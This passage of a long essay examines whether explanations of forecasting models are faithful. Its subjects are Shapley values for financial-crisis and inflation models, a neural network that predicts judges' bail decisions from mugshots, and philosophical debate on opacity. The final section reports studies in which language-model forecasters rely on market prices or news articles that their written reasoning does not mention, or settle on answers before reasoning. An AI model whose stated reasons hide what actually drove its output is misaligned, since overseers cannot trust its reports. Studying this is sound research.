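An indicator's apparent importance can depend heavily on which other indicators are in the model. The debt service ratio, which measures the burden of interest payments, had the largest weight (0.615) in a logistic regression without the yield curve or global credit. Its weight fell to 0.158 when the researchers added global credit and the two yield curve slopes. They calculate the ratio from credit and the long-term interest rate, so it overlaps with the indicators they added.

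### Two versions of the Shapley value

The formula requires forecasts from incomplete information, but most models cannot run with an input missing, so researchers have to fill in the unknown indicators, usually in one of two ways. The interventional version uses values from the data as a whole, ignoring what the known indicators imply about the unknown ones. The conditional version uses only values that are likely given the known indicators.

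Suppose a model's output is simply *x*₁, and a second indicator, *x*₂, always equals *x*₁. Both have an average of 0, and today both are 1. The forecast is 0 when the model knows neither indicator, and 1 when it knows *x*₁ or both. The two versions disagree about the forecast when it knows only *x*₂:

| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast with only *x*₂ known | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of *x*₁ | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1 | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5 |
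| Shapley value of *x*₂ | ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0 | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5 |

The model ignores *x*₂, so the interventional attribution, (1, 0), describes the model. The conditional attribution, (0.5, 0.5), instead describes the data, in which either indicator can be inferred from the other.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the purpose, though some researchers have argued that one version is right in general. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and looked for the changes that would most reduce an applicant's predicted risk. Changing the inputs with the highest interventional values reduced it much more than changing those with the highest conditional values, because conditional values can be high for inputs that the model doesn't use.

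The conditional version works better in their other example. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. Their model tended to use only a few genes from each correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40, because a gene the model didn't use could still receive credit if it was correlated with one the model did use.

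Only the interventional version is faithful in the sense used here. The conditional version isn't necessarily correct about the world either. In the two-indicator example, it would give (0.5, 0.5) whether crises followed *x*₁, *x*₂ or some common cause. In the gene example, it improved the list of candidates but also gave some of the attribution to genes that merely correlate with the right ones.

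Each version also has a practical weakness. The interventional version may run the model on combinations of indicators that never occur, such as a domestic credit boom with every other indicator taken from a slump. The conditional version requires an estimate of how all the indicators depend on one another, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found this version highly sensitive to sparse data. Crisis data are sparse, with 1,249 observations of 12 indicators. Bluwstein and colleagues used the interventional version, filling in unknown indicators with values from the whole training set, so the drivers they report describe the model.

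### What an attribution cannot show

Suppose a model uses only credit growth, and forecasts a 10% risk of crisis for one country against an average forecast of 4%. Credit growth then has a Shapley value of 6 percentage points. This value does not show whether slightly slower credit growth would lower the forecast, because it would be the same whether the model's risk curve was rising, flat or falling at that country's level of credit growth.

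Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general result of this kind. It holds under these conditions:

- The attributions add up to the forecast minus the average forecast over a set of reference cases.
- If the model is just a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then an input's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The input varies continuously, and the reference cases include values outside the small range that the user is asking about.
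- The model is of a type flexible enough to take any piecewise linear shape outside that range, as neural networks can.

Under these conditions, any attribution is compatible with any behaviour of the model near the case in question. Someone who uses only the attribution to predict whether increasing an input would raise or lower the output cannot be sure of doing better than chance. A positive attribution doesn't imply that increasing the input would raise the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't imply that the model ignores the input.

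Interventional Shapley values meet the conditions on the method, but conditional Shapley values do not, because they can give part of the attribution to an input whose own function is zero, as in the example above. Tree models do not strictly meet the last condition because their outputs change in steps, but the minister's mistake is just as possible with them.

The theorem covers the worst case, and attribution methods might do better on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested neural networks on five tables of data and three sets of images. Shapley values and a related method, Integrated Gradients, performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. On some of the tables, measuring how the output responds to a tiny change in the input worked much better.

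Their remedy is to run the model many times with different inputs. The minister's advisers could enter lower values of credit growth and see how the forecast changes, which takes little computation with 12 indicators. This would not show whether slower credit growth would prevent a crisis.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions if one group of inputs is correlated, but that attributions to whole groups can succeed. In the example with *x*₁ and *x*₂, the pair together has a value of 1 in both versions. However, the explanation no longer distinguishes between members of the group.

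### Checking the drivers against past crises

A Shapley value depends only on the model and its inputs, so a driver can have a large value even if it makes the forecasts worse. Joseph (2019), in *Parametric inference with universal function approximators*, proposed a test that brings in the outcomes. It fits a regression to the Shapley values in place of the original indicators:

outcome = *φ*₀ + *β*₁*φ*₁ + *β*₂*φ*₂ + … + error

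*φ*₀ is the average forecast. An indicator's *β* should be about 1 if the model has learned its relationship to the outcome perfectly, and about 0 if the indicator contributes only noise. The regression has to use data that the model did not train on.

Joseph is also a co-author of the crisis study, which uses a logistic version of the test. The coefficients in this table are on a different scale, so 1 has no special meaning, but they should still be positive:

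| Indicator | Share of attribution | Coefficient (standard error) | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global slope | 23% | 0.55 (0.11) | below 0.001 |
| Global credit | 18% | 0.33 (0.08) | below 0.001 |
| Domestic slope | 11% | 0.37 (0.11) | 0.001 |
| Domestic credit | 11% | 0.34 (0.08) | below 0.001 |
| Debt service ratio | 5% | 0.06 (0.09) | 0.47 |
| Investment | 4% | 0.18 (0.07) | 0.01 |

The debt service ratio and investment affect the forecasts about equally, but only investment's contributions correlate with actual crises. The test can therefore identify a variable that affects the model's forecasts but doesn't help predict crises. It cannot show that a variable causes crises, because a symptom's contributions would also correlate with them. The *p*-values are probably too small, because the standard errors treat countries in the same year as independent, although many entered the 2007–08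 crisis together.

A flat or inverted yield curve often precedes a recession, and recessions often accompany financial crises, so the curve's slope might forecast only the recession. To test this, Bluwstein and colleagues looked separately at the 26 pre-crisis observations with no recession close to the crisis. In a logistic regression, the domestic slope still predicted these crises (weight −0.62, standard error 0.25). The global slope, the model's most important driver, did not (weight −0.20, standard error 0.25). It may therefore be mainly a sign of a coming global recession, though 26 observations are too few to be sure.

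### Waiting for the next crisis

The full database records 90 crises in 17 countries, or about one per country every 28 years. That is six per decade on average, but they come in clusters, so the next useful test of a named driver may be decades away. Bluwstein and colleagues say they cannot reliably test a model trained on the 2007–08 crisis, because too few observations follow it. Global credit growth was by far the most important predictor in the years around that crisis, but not in any other period they examined, so most of the evidence that it drives crises comes from one episode.

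Economists disagree about what drives crises. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022), in *Predictable Financial Crises*, emphasise rapid growth in both credit and asset prices. In their data since the Second World War, a crisis followed this combination within three years about 40% of the time, compared with 7% in normal times. Bluwstein and colleagues find asset prices less important and the yield curve more so, and point out that Greenwood and colleagues did not consider the yield curve. The most informative cases would be countries with booming asset prices and a steep yield curve, or with neither, but a few dozen crises do not provide many of these.

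Policy can also change the relationship between an indicator and crises before enough cases accumulate. Suppose a model gives a warning because of rapid credit growth, regulators make banks hold more capital, and no crisis follows. The warning will look like a false alarm even if the explanation was right. If regulators always respond this way, credit growth will stop predicting crises, although it would still be dangerous without the response.

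Bluwstein and colleagues suggest that some of their model's false alarms may be cases where policy prevented a crisis. This is plausible, but one could explain away any false alarm this way. A fair test would check whether the authorities intervened in those cases, and whether alarms without an intervention were followed by crises more often than alarms with one.

Even the date of a crisis can be disputed. The model missed Japan's crisis, dated to 1997, and its repeated warnings in the late 1980s and early 1990s count as false alarms. Some other databases date the start of the crisis to 1992, which would make some of those warnings correct.

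### Forecasts as weights on past episodes

Some economic models use so many indicators that a list of drivers is hard to read. Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2024), in *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts*, describe a forecast in terms of past dates instead. Their data contain 1,732 inputs but only about 250 quarters. Many models' forecasts can be rewritten as a weighted sum of past outcomes:

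forecast = *w*₁*y*₁ + *w*₂*y*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*y*ₙ

Each *y* is the outcome in a past quarter, and each *w* reflects how strongly the model treats that quarter as similar to the present. Suppose inflation was 2%, 3% and 10% in three past quarters. Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give a forecast of 3.1%, while weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 give 6.2%. A weight can also be negative if the model treats a past quarter as the opposite of today.

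Goulet Coulombe and colleagues applied this to US inflation after the pandemic. For early 2021, an ordinary neural network and a boosted-tree model gave most weight to the years just before the pandemic and forecast inflation only slightly above 2%. Another model gave much more weight to 1974–1986. By the second quarter, a neural network with a structure based on economic theory gave much of its weight to both inflation surges of the 1970s. The researchers conclude that an analyst with these weights would have had quantitative grounds in mid-2021 to expect high inflation.

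That conclusion benefits from hindsight. The analyst would have seen some models pointing to the 1970s and others to the 2010s, and could not have known which comparison was right. In 2022, several models gave heavy weight to earlier periods of rising interest rates, which was a sensible comparison, but they wrongly forecast a significant contraction.

The weighted sum describes a linear model exactly. For neural networks and trees, it holds fixed what the model has learned about which quarters are similar. Deleting the 1970s from the training data would change that too, so the weights can't be used to work out what the model would have forecast without the 1970s. Retraining the model without those years would show that. In a 2026 presentation, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues list confidence bands for the weights as future work, so nobody can yet say how much a given weight might change with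 slightly different data.

*LGB+* extends the method to a model that combines a linear part with decision trees, and calculates separate weights for each part. An economist can then see whether the two parts of a forecast depend on the same episodes.

### Inflation, where outcomes arrive every month

Statistical agencies publish inflation figures monthly, so economists can test explanations of inflation forecasts much sooner than explanations of crisis forecasts. Several recent studies reduce the problem of correlated indicators by grouping them. *Deep-π* uses Shapley values to divide its estimate of the inflation trend among nine groups. Nine groups form only 512 combinations, so the researchers can calculate each month's values exactly. They set the groups left out of a combination to their historical medians, so the values describe the network rather than the correlations in the data.

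*Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) instead takes the improvement in accuracy from adding data on individual prices and divides it among groups of variables. A group has a positive value if it reduces the forecast errors on average and a negative value if it increases them. This is closer to a test of whether the drivers are correct, because the calculation includes the outcomes. Like Joseph's regression, though, it scores variables on how well they predict inflation, whether or not they cause it.

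A more ambitious use of attributions is to infer an economic law from them. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) applies Shapley values to the best machine-learning model of Canadian inflation to derive a Phillips curve, the relationship between unemployment and inflation. The resulting curve describes how the model uses unemployment, which may differ from how unemployment affects prices. If a central bank successfully controls inflation by raising interest rates whenever low unemployment threatens to push it up, the data will show little relationship between unemployment and inflation. A model trained on such data can forecast well and still produce a nearly flat curve. If a government relied on that curve and told the bank to stop, low unemployment would push up inflation in a way the curve did not predict.

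It is also unclear whether these models forecast better than professionals. In the tests described earlier, neither a language model nor *Deep-π* consistently beat professional forecasters. The models that Goulet Coulombe and colleagues explain have a mixed record even against a simple projection from the last four quarters. For inflation from 2020 to early 2024, the boosted trees' typical error was 20% smaller than the projection's, and the ordinary neural network's was 50% larger.

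Machine learning can forecast poorly even when its inputs are professional forecasts. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) compared ways to combine professional forecasts of GDP growth. A standard machine-learning method had an average error of 1.89, compared with 1.10 for the plain average of the forecasts. A method designed to learn its weights more cautiously had an error of 1.03.

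## Judges and mugshots: using a predictor only as a source of hypotheses

Court decisions offer far more chances to test an explanation than financial crises, the next of which may be decades away. US police arrest over 10 million people a year, and judges must typically decide within two days whether a defendant will await trial at home or in jail. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) used such decisions to turn a neural network's predictions into hypotheses about judges.

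Their method provides the strongest argument for not worrying about faithfulness. If researchers can test a hypothesis directly against the world, it may not matter whether the hypothesis describes the network it came from.

### Predicting whom judges jail

By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or commit another crime. Ludwig and Mullainathan collected records of 81,166 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, from 2017 to early 2020, and the mugshots that the sheriff publishes. After dropping unusable cases, they trained their models on 22,696 cases and reported results on another 9,604, in which judges jailed 23% of defendants. They did not use a further 19,009 cases until a journal had accepted the article, then repeated the analysis on them and got similar results. To prevent leakage, they never put the same person in both the training and the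 test data.

One model used the charge, criminal record, age and gender. The other, a neural network, used only the pixels of the mugshot. Together they had an AUC of 0.780, and the network alone had 0.625. Guessing gives 0.5, so the network alone achieved (0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5) = 45% of the combined improvement over chance. Measured by R², its share is 27%. Judges jailed defendants in the top quarter of the network's predictions 20 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter. The difference in jailing rates between violent and non-violent charges was only 5 points.

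To check whether the network had only rediscovered known biases, the researchers controlled for gender, age, race, skin tone and four impressions that psychologists have linked to judgments of faces: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. They also controlled for guesses by members of the public about which defendants the judges had jailed. The weight on the network's prediction fell only from 0.70 to 0.62, so most of its predictive power came from something other than these factors.

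Whether the network is superhuman depends on whom it is compared with. Members of the public who saw pairs of mugshots picked the jailed defendant 51.4% of the time, barely better than chance. Fifteen staff from a public defender's office and a legal aid society did about as well as the network on 360 predictions. The staff's guesses and the network's predictions each explained about 1.7% of the variation in judges' decisions, and together they explained 3.4%. The two therefore had little in common, and the network had apparently found something that these professionals did not use.

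### Faces made to differ in the prediction

Two real faces differ in many ways, most of them irrelevant to the prediction. Attribution doesn't help much either. When Ludwig and Mullainathan used it on a network that predicts age, it highlighted nearly the whole face without showing how the face would have to change to look older.

They therefore made pairs of synthetic faces with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. The generator turns a list of numbers, *z*, into a face, *G*(*z*). The researchers changed *z* in many small steps, each in the direction that most increased the predicted chance of jail, *m*:

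*z*′ = *z* + *ε* × (gradient of *m*(*G*(*z*)) with respect to *z*)

Here *ε* is the size of the step. Changing the pixels directly would also raise the prediction, but the result would soon stop looking like a face.

They first tried the method on age, where they knew the right answer. Participants picked the older face in 97.8% of pairs, and 81.5% of their descriptions of the difference mentioned age or hair colour.

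Then 54 people looked at pairs of faces that differed in the predicted chance of jail (in one pair, from 13% to 41%). They guessed which face had the higher prediction and learned the answer after each guess. Their accuracy began near 50% and reached 67% after 30 pairs. When asked to describe the difference, nearly 40% mentioned how well-groomed the person looked. The researchers left this step to outsiders because the researchers themselves might have projected their own ideas onto the faces.

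To find another trait, they trained a new network on pairs of jailed and released defendants with similar ratings for grooming and skin tone. About 22% of the 52 people who saw the resulting faces mentioned how full or heavy the face was. The predicted chance of jail was lower for well-groomed and for heavy-faced defendants.

### How much the two traits account for

A separate group of 343 people rated the real mugshots for each trait on a nine-point scale. The researchers could then compare the ratings with the network's predictions and with judges' decisions. The table gives the share of the variation (adjusted R²) that each set of variables explains:

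| Variables | Network's predictions | Judges' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Well-groomed | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Heavy-faced | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| Both new traits | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Demographics, skin tone and the four impressions | 22.0% | 1.6% |
| All of these and the public's guesses | 27.3% | 2.2% |
| Network's prediction alone | – | 3.3% |

The two traits are a very incomplete explanation of the network. Even with every known factor added, 73% of the variation in its predictions remains unexplained, though some of that may be noise that has nothing to do with judges. The ratings are also noisy, with a correlation of only 0.14 between two people's grooming scores for the same photograph. The researchers averaged about 11 ratings per photograph in the test data, and a standard correction for the remaining noise would raise grooming's share from 2.5% to about 4%.

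The traits do better as hypotheses about judges. Judges jailed the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, and the most heavy-faced quarter 7 points less often than the least heavy-faced. The evidence for heavy faces is stronger. After the researchers controlled for the other trait and all the known factors, each extra point on the heavy-faced scale was associated with a chance of jail 2.2 percentage points lower (standard error 0.4). The figure for grooming was 1.0 (standard error 0.5), which is barely distinguishable from chance.

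Both ideas also seem to be new to people who work in the courts. When Ludwig and Mullainathan asked the 15 professionals what judges base their decisions on, race was the only aspect of appearance that came up.

### From prediction to cause

The ratings and the locked-away cases test whether the traits predict judges' decisions, not whether judges respond to the traits. Judges also read the police report and may hear from the defendant's family, and the data include neither. If well-groomed defendants tend to have supportive relatives in court, grooming would predict release even if judges ignored it. Testing on new cases from the same county would not reveal the mistake, because grooming and family support would be linked in those cases too.

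Bail is another possible confounder. The study counts defendants as released if they went home without paying bail or paid it within three days, so it counts some people as jailed because they couldn't raise the money. People with more money may also be better groomed. Ludwig and Mullainathan controlled for socioeconomic status, but they measured it by asking people to judge it from the mugshots, which is a poor guide to whether someone can pay bail.

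In an experiment, Ludwig and Mullainathan also altered synthetic faces to look more or less well-groomed or heavy-faced, gave each one a random charge and criminal record, and asked members of the public to decide as if they were the judge. Participants were more likely to jail the less well-groomed and less heavy-faced defendants. Grooming had as large an effect as a change of 4 percentile points in predicted rearrest risk, and heavy-facedness had as large an effect as a change of 6. This is good evidence that appearance can influence such decisions, but the participants were not judges. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that only a field experiment could settle whether it influences judges, and suggest changing defendants' grooming before their hearings or varying the size of the screen on which a judge sees them.

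It is also unclear whether the network computes either trait. Its output differs between the paired faces, but the faces differ in many ways at once, and the ratings are only correlated with the output. A direct test would be to run the network on the experiment's altered faces and, as a control, on faces altered by the same amount in random directions.

At least one trait, heavy-facedness, seems not to match exactly what the network computes. When the researchers added the network's prediction to the regression, grooming no longer helped to predict judges' decisions, as one would expect if the network already captured it. Heavy-facedness kept about half its weight. People who looked at the network's faces had therefore named a trait that helps to predict judges' decisions beyond what the network's own output can. This makes the trait a flawed explanation of the network, although the extra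 information is useful for studying judges.

### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which someone comes up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which they give reasons to accept it. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) argues that a network's opacity does no harm in the context of discovery but becomes a problem when scientists treat the network's output as a finding in its own right. Duede holds that they then usually need to know the network's logic, because past accuracy alone doesn't meet the standard of justification in most sciences.

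Duede's best example comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's geometry and its signature, a whole number that comes from algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. An attribution method picked out three measurements as the most important. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the slope, and guessed at a formula. They found counterexamples, revised the formula and proved that every hyperbolic knot *K* (a large class of knots) satisfies

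|2*σ*(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* × vol(*K*) × inj(*K*)⁻³

Here *σ* is the signature, *c* is a constant, vol is the volume of the space around the knot, and inj measures how narrow that space gets. The proof does not refer to the network, so the theorem would hold even if the attribution had been completely unfaithful.

Duede's other example, the aftershock network, counts against the argument. Duede describes the stress quantities as an improved theory with its own justification, partly because they forecast better than the Coulomb measure. But distance and slip forecast aftershock locations just as well, so this justification is much weaker than the proof about knots.

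### Evidence that links a model to the world

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, claims more broadly that scientists can understand a phenomenon through a model they don't fully understand. The main limit is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

Sullivan starts with a simulation by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two kinds of coins sit on a checkerboard and a coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are its own kind. The board ends up segregated, which shows how mild preferences could segregate a city. This conclusion doesn't depend on the code used to run the simulation. Finding out whether mild preferences actually do segregate cities requires evidence about where real people choose to live, which researchers gathered only years later.

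Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

| Network | Evidence linking it to the phenomenon |
|---|---|
| Identifies skin cancer from photographs | Strong. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. |
| Predicts 78 medical problems from patients' records | Partial. It seems to rely in part on doctors' earlier decisions to order tests. |
| Predicts sexual orientation from dating-site photographs | Very weak. It relies partly on grooming and photographic conventions, which reveal nothing about the origins of sexual orientation. |

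In Sullivan's view, the skin cancer network provides the most understanding and the dating-site network the least, so opacity can't explain the difference.

By this standard, the mugshot network is somewhere in the middle. Judges can see grooming, so it could affect their decisions, and the experiment with the public adds some support for this. The field experiment would provide much of the missing evidence.

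### Critics of the argument

In *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, Räz and Beisbart (2022) reply that poor understanding of neural networks does limit what scientists can understand by using them. They accept Sullivan's claim for a weak kind of understanding but reject it for explanatory understanding, which involves grasping why something happens.

Sullivan's own examples give some support to this reply. Schelling wrote the rule that moves the coins, so everyone knew which hypothesis to test, whereas nobody wrote the rule that a trained network follows. *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, Sullivan's response to two other critics, acknowledges that machine-learning models start from data rather than from a theory or hypothesis. Medical knowledge about moles supports the skin cancer network only if the network's output depends on the mole and not, say, on the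 lighting in the photograph. Sullivan accepts that someone who knows only a model's inputs and outputs will understand very little, and recommends attribution maps to rule out networks that rely on irrelevant features, such as the snow behind wolves in photographs. Establishing the link therefore already requires a rough but faithful account of what the network depends on.

Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions the comparison with simple models like Schelling's and treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without deriving it from a theory. Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, tries to settle the debate by working out when a network can give people explanatory understanding.

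Another objection is about trust. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argues that science depends on people who can take responsibility for their contributions, and that nobody can take appropriate responsibility for the workings of an opaque system. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, disagrees and points out that human thinking is opaque in similar ways. This is a good defence of using networks for discovery, since scientists often can't explain where their ideas came from. It is a weaker defence of using them for justification, because colleagues expect reasons they can check.

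### When faithfulness matters again

Duede's argument is convincing when an independent test exists, but few tests are as conclusive as a mathematical proof. Suppose a test confirms 80% of true hypotheses and mistakenly confirms 5% of false ones. If one in ten of a network's suggestions is true, a suggestion that passes has a 64% chance of being true. If only one in a hundred is true, the chance is 14%. A second independent test would raise the 14% to 72%, so researchers can make up for a poor source of hypotheses by running more tests if the tests are easy to run. Field experiments in courtrooms are not, so researchers who rely on them need better suggestions to begin with, and a faithful account of a network that predicts well may provide them.

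The method also depends on people being able to name what they see. Ludwig and Mullainathan accept that it cannot produce concepts people don't yet understand. The researchers who taught AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters were looking for concepts of that kind.

The argument fails when the only evidence for an explanation is the forecaster's record. For example, someone might conclude that the slope of the global yield curve probably drives financial crises because a model that forecasts them well depends on it. If the model doesn't actually depend on the slope, its accuracy is no reason to believe this. Even if it does, the slope may only be a symptom. Researchers could test the effect of grooming in a courtroom without the network, but they can't randomly vary the global yield curve and count the crises that follow.

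## Language models: the written reasons behind event forecasts

A language model can write out reasons for its forecast, unlike the network that predicted judges' decisions, which left people to look at its faces and name what they saw. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that colds would become half as common by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8, and put the probability at 7%. Its rationale cited 212 sources and named four obstacles: more than 200 viruses cause colds, the project that aims to stop them has a tight timetable, people may not bother to use a nasal spray against a mild illness, and the US does not routinely count colds.

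A system from another company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. This agreement is some evidence for the number but very little for the reasons, because different reasons can lead to the same number. Even in 2040, a single outcome won't show which obstacles mattered. All four reasons are sensible, but the 7% may not have depended on them.

### How the forecasters compare with people

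Language models have quickly caught up with expert forecasters. Wilson reports that in the contest between Metaculus professionals and the ten best bots, the bots trailed by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026, before the near tie that summer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot led the summer Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen and had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people.

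Alexander (2026) concludes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. There is good evidence that they equal top humans, but still only thin evidence that they beat them. FutureSearch says it is beating the stock market by 25%, though Alexander notes that this could be luck. Trading profits also depend on speed, not just accuracy, since a bot can bet on hundreds of markets a week.

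ForecastBench generates dataset questions from statistics such as share prices and takes market questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Market questions often call for judgment about one-off events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that 17 entries ranked above superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. A system from Cassi AI, one of those statistically level with superforecasters overall, also ranked above them on market questions.

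Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, has other objections to ForecastBench besides the age of its human baseline. One is that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although earlier research found that teams do better. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that AI developers now know where the dataset questions come from and can prepare for them. A forecaster quoted in its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that, with enough AI entries, one will eventually beat the baseline by chance. These are good reasons to doubt that AI is ahead, but weaker reasons to doubt that it is level, because the live contests also show it level. Some papers claim parity from retrospective tests alone, but Metaculus's synthesis *AI forecasting in 2026* treats those claims as inconclusive because many of the papers report leakage.

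### Forecasts that follow the market price

Each market question on ForecastBench comes with a recent market price, which is the crowd's probability for the event. Some models seem to copy it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly. A model could write a long rationale about troop movements even if it took its forecast from the price.

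Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting the price unchanged. ForecastBench converts the Brier score, after an adjustment for difficulty, to an index on which higher is better:

index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
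| The price itself, unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None demonstrably beat it once Dominus corrected for the number of tests, though Cassi and the superforecasters came close.

Dominus warns that a forecast's resemblance to the price doesn't show how the model made the forecast. The first two rows of the table are stronger evidence because they come from an intervention, in which ForecastBench ran the same models on the same questions with and without the price. The price improved the score in 29 of 30 runs, so it influences these models' forecasts, and a faithful rationale should mention it. Some rationales do. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system said that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers" to forecast a US interest-rate decision. Superforecasters saw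 the ForecastBench prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. Neither Dominus nor Good Judgment counts how often a model uses the price without mentioning it.

### Removing one news article

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar intervention with news articles. Most of the experiments used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small language model (8 billion parameters) that the company Eternis trained to forecast. A typical question asks where a court hearing will take place, and the prompt usually includes several news articles. The model writes out its reasoning, then a short answer and the probability that this answer is right.

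The model is not a superhuman forecaster. It gets about 37% of its answers right while stating an average confidence of about 50%. Its accuracy depends heavily on whether the articles mention the correct answer. It is right 86–94% of the time when they do and about 30% of the time when they don't.

For 354 questions, the researchers removed one article at a time, which gave 1,303 altered prompts. They ran the model three times on every original and altered prompt and averaged the three stated probabilities. If the average moved by more than 5 percentage points, they counted the article as influential. They also measured how much the reasoning changed:

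change in reasoning = (similarity among the original texts) − (similarity between original and altered texts)

Similarity combines overlap in words with overlap in character sequences. If the original texts are 40% similar to one another and 34% similar to the texts written without the article, the change is 6 points. If the second figure were 41%, the change would be −1 point, and the reasoning would count as unchanged.

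Changes in the forecasts correlated only weakly with changes in the reasoning (rank correlation 0.215). Of the 460 article removals that counted as influential, 107 (23%) left the reasoning unchanged. In those cases, the forecast seems to have depended on an article that made no difference to the written reasons.

The 23% is uncertain, partly because each prompt was run only three times. If the stated probability has a standard deviation of 10 points across runs of the same prompt, two averages of three runs will differ by more than 5 points 54% of the time by chance alone. If the standard deviation is 5 points, this will happen 22% of the time. Since 35% of the removals counted as influential, many of those may have had no real effect. Every removal for a question is also compared with the same three original runs, so one unusual run can make all of that question's articles look influential.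 Running each original prompt six times and comparing one half with the other would show how often chance alone produces a difference of more than 5 points.

Text similarity is an imperfect measure of whether the reasoning changed. It can miss a reversed argument, because changing "likely" to "unlikely" hardly alters the text, and it can count a reworded argument as changed when the reasons are the same. Even when removing an article has no effect on the reasoning, chance will push the measured change above zero about half the time, and the reasoning will count as changed, which can hide unfaithful reasoning. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 23%. Checking whether the original reasoning mentioned the influential article would be more direct. The researchers recorded such mentions but based their main result on text similarity.

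The method also misses some influential articles, because the stated probability refers to whatever answer the model gives. If removing an article changes the answer from Paris to Geneva, with 60% confidence in both, the measured shift is zero.

Two of the paper's authors work at Eternis, which has little to gain from showing that its model's reasoning is incomplete. The others work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and have more to gain from the paper's positive results about probes.

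### Adding a false article

In a second experiment, Sarfati and colleagues added a misleading article to each of 489 questions. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the articles and judged whether the forecaster's reasoning mentioned them.

| | Reasoning mentions the article | Reasoning does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast follows the article** | 81.2% | 2.5% |
| **Forecast does not follow it** | 14.7% | 1.6% |

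When the model followed a false article, its reasoning almost always mentioned the article. In most of these cases, the explanation was faithful but incorrect, and a reader could find the problem by looking up the article.

In 2.9% of the questions where the model followed the article, its reasoning never mentioned the article. Sarfati and colleagues caution against comparing this figure directly with the 23% from the removal experiment. The 2.9% comes from a judge that read the reasoning, while the 23% comes from a measure of text similarity. The 2.9% is also lenient, because a question counted as mentioning the article if any of its three runs did. Counted by individual runs, the figure is 3.8%. An invented article that points to a different answer may also stand out more than an ordinary news report. Having the judge read the texts from the removal experiment would show how much of the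 gap comes from the difference in method.

### Answering without reasoning

If the written reasoning produces the forecast, the model should often give a different answer without it. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on a larger, 32-billion-parameter model from Eternis. They inserted an empty reasoning section so the model had to answer immediately.

On 67% of the test questions, the immediate answer matched the answer the model gave most often after reasoning. On two sets of questions from Al Jazeera's news coverage, the figures were 64% and 56%. Reasoning raised accuracy on the test questions by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases and led to the same wrong answer in 72%.

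The researchers conclude that the forecast is largely fixed before the reasoning begins. The 67% would be easier to interpret if we also knew how often two batches of reasoned runs agree, because the model's answers also vary from run to run when it reasons. If the most common answers in two such batches matched 80% of the time, 67% would be close to the maximum we could expect.

The experiment shows that, for most questions, the model can reach its answer without the written steps. Even when the answer is fixed in advance, the written reasons may still be accurate, because the model may have used the same evidence while processing the prompt. The reasoning could also be enough to produce the answer by itself, even if removing it changes nothing because the model has another way to reach the same answer. Researchers could test this by editing a key step in the reasoning and checking whether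 the answer changes.

### What the probe reads

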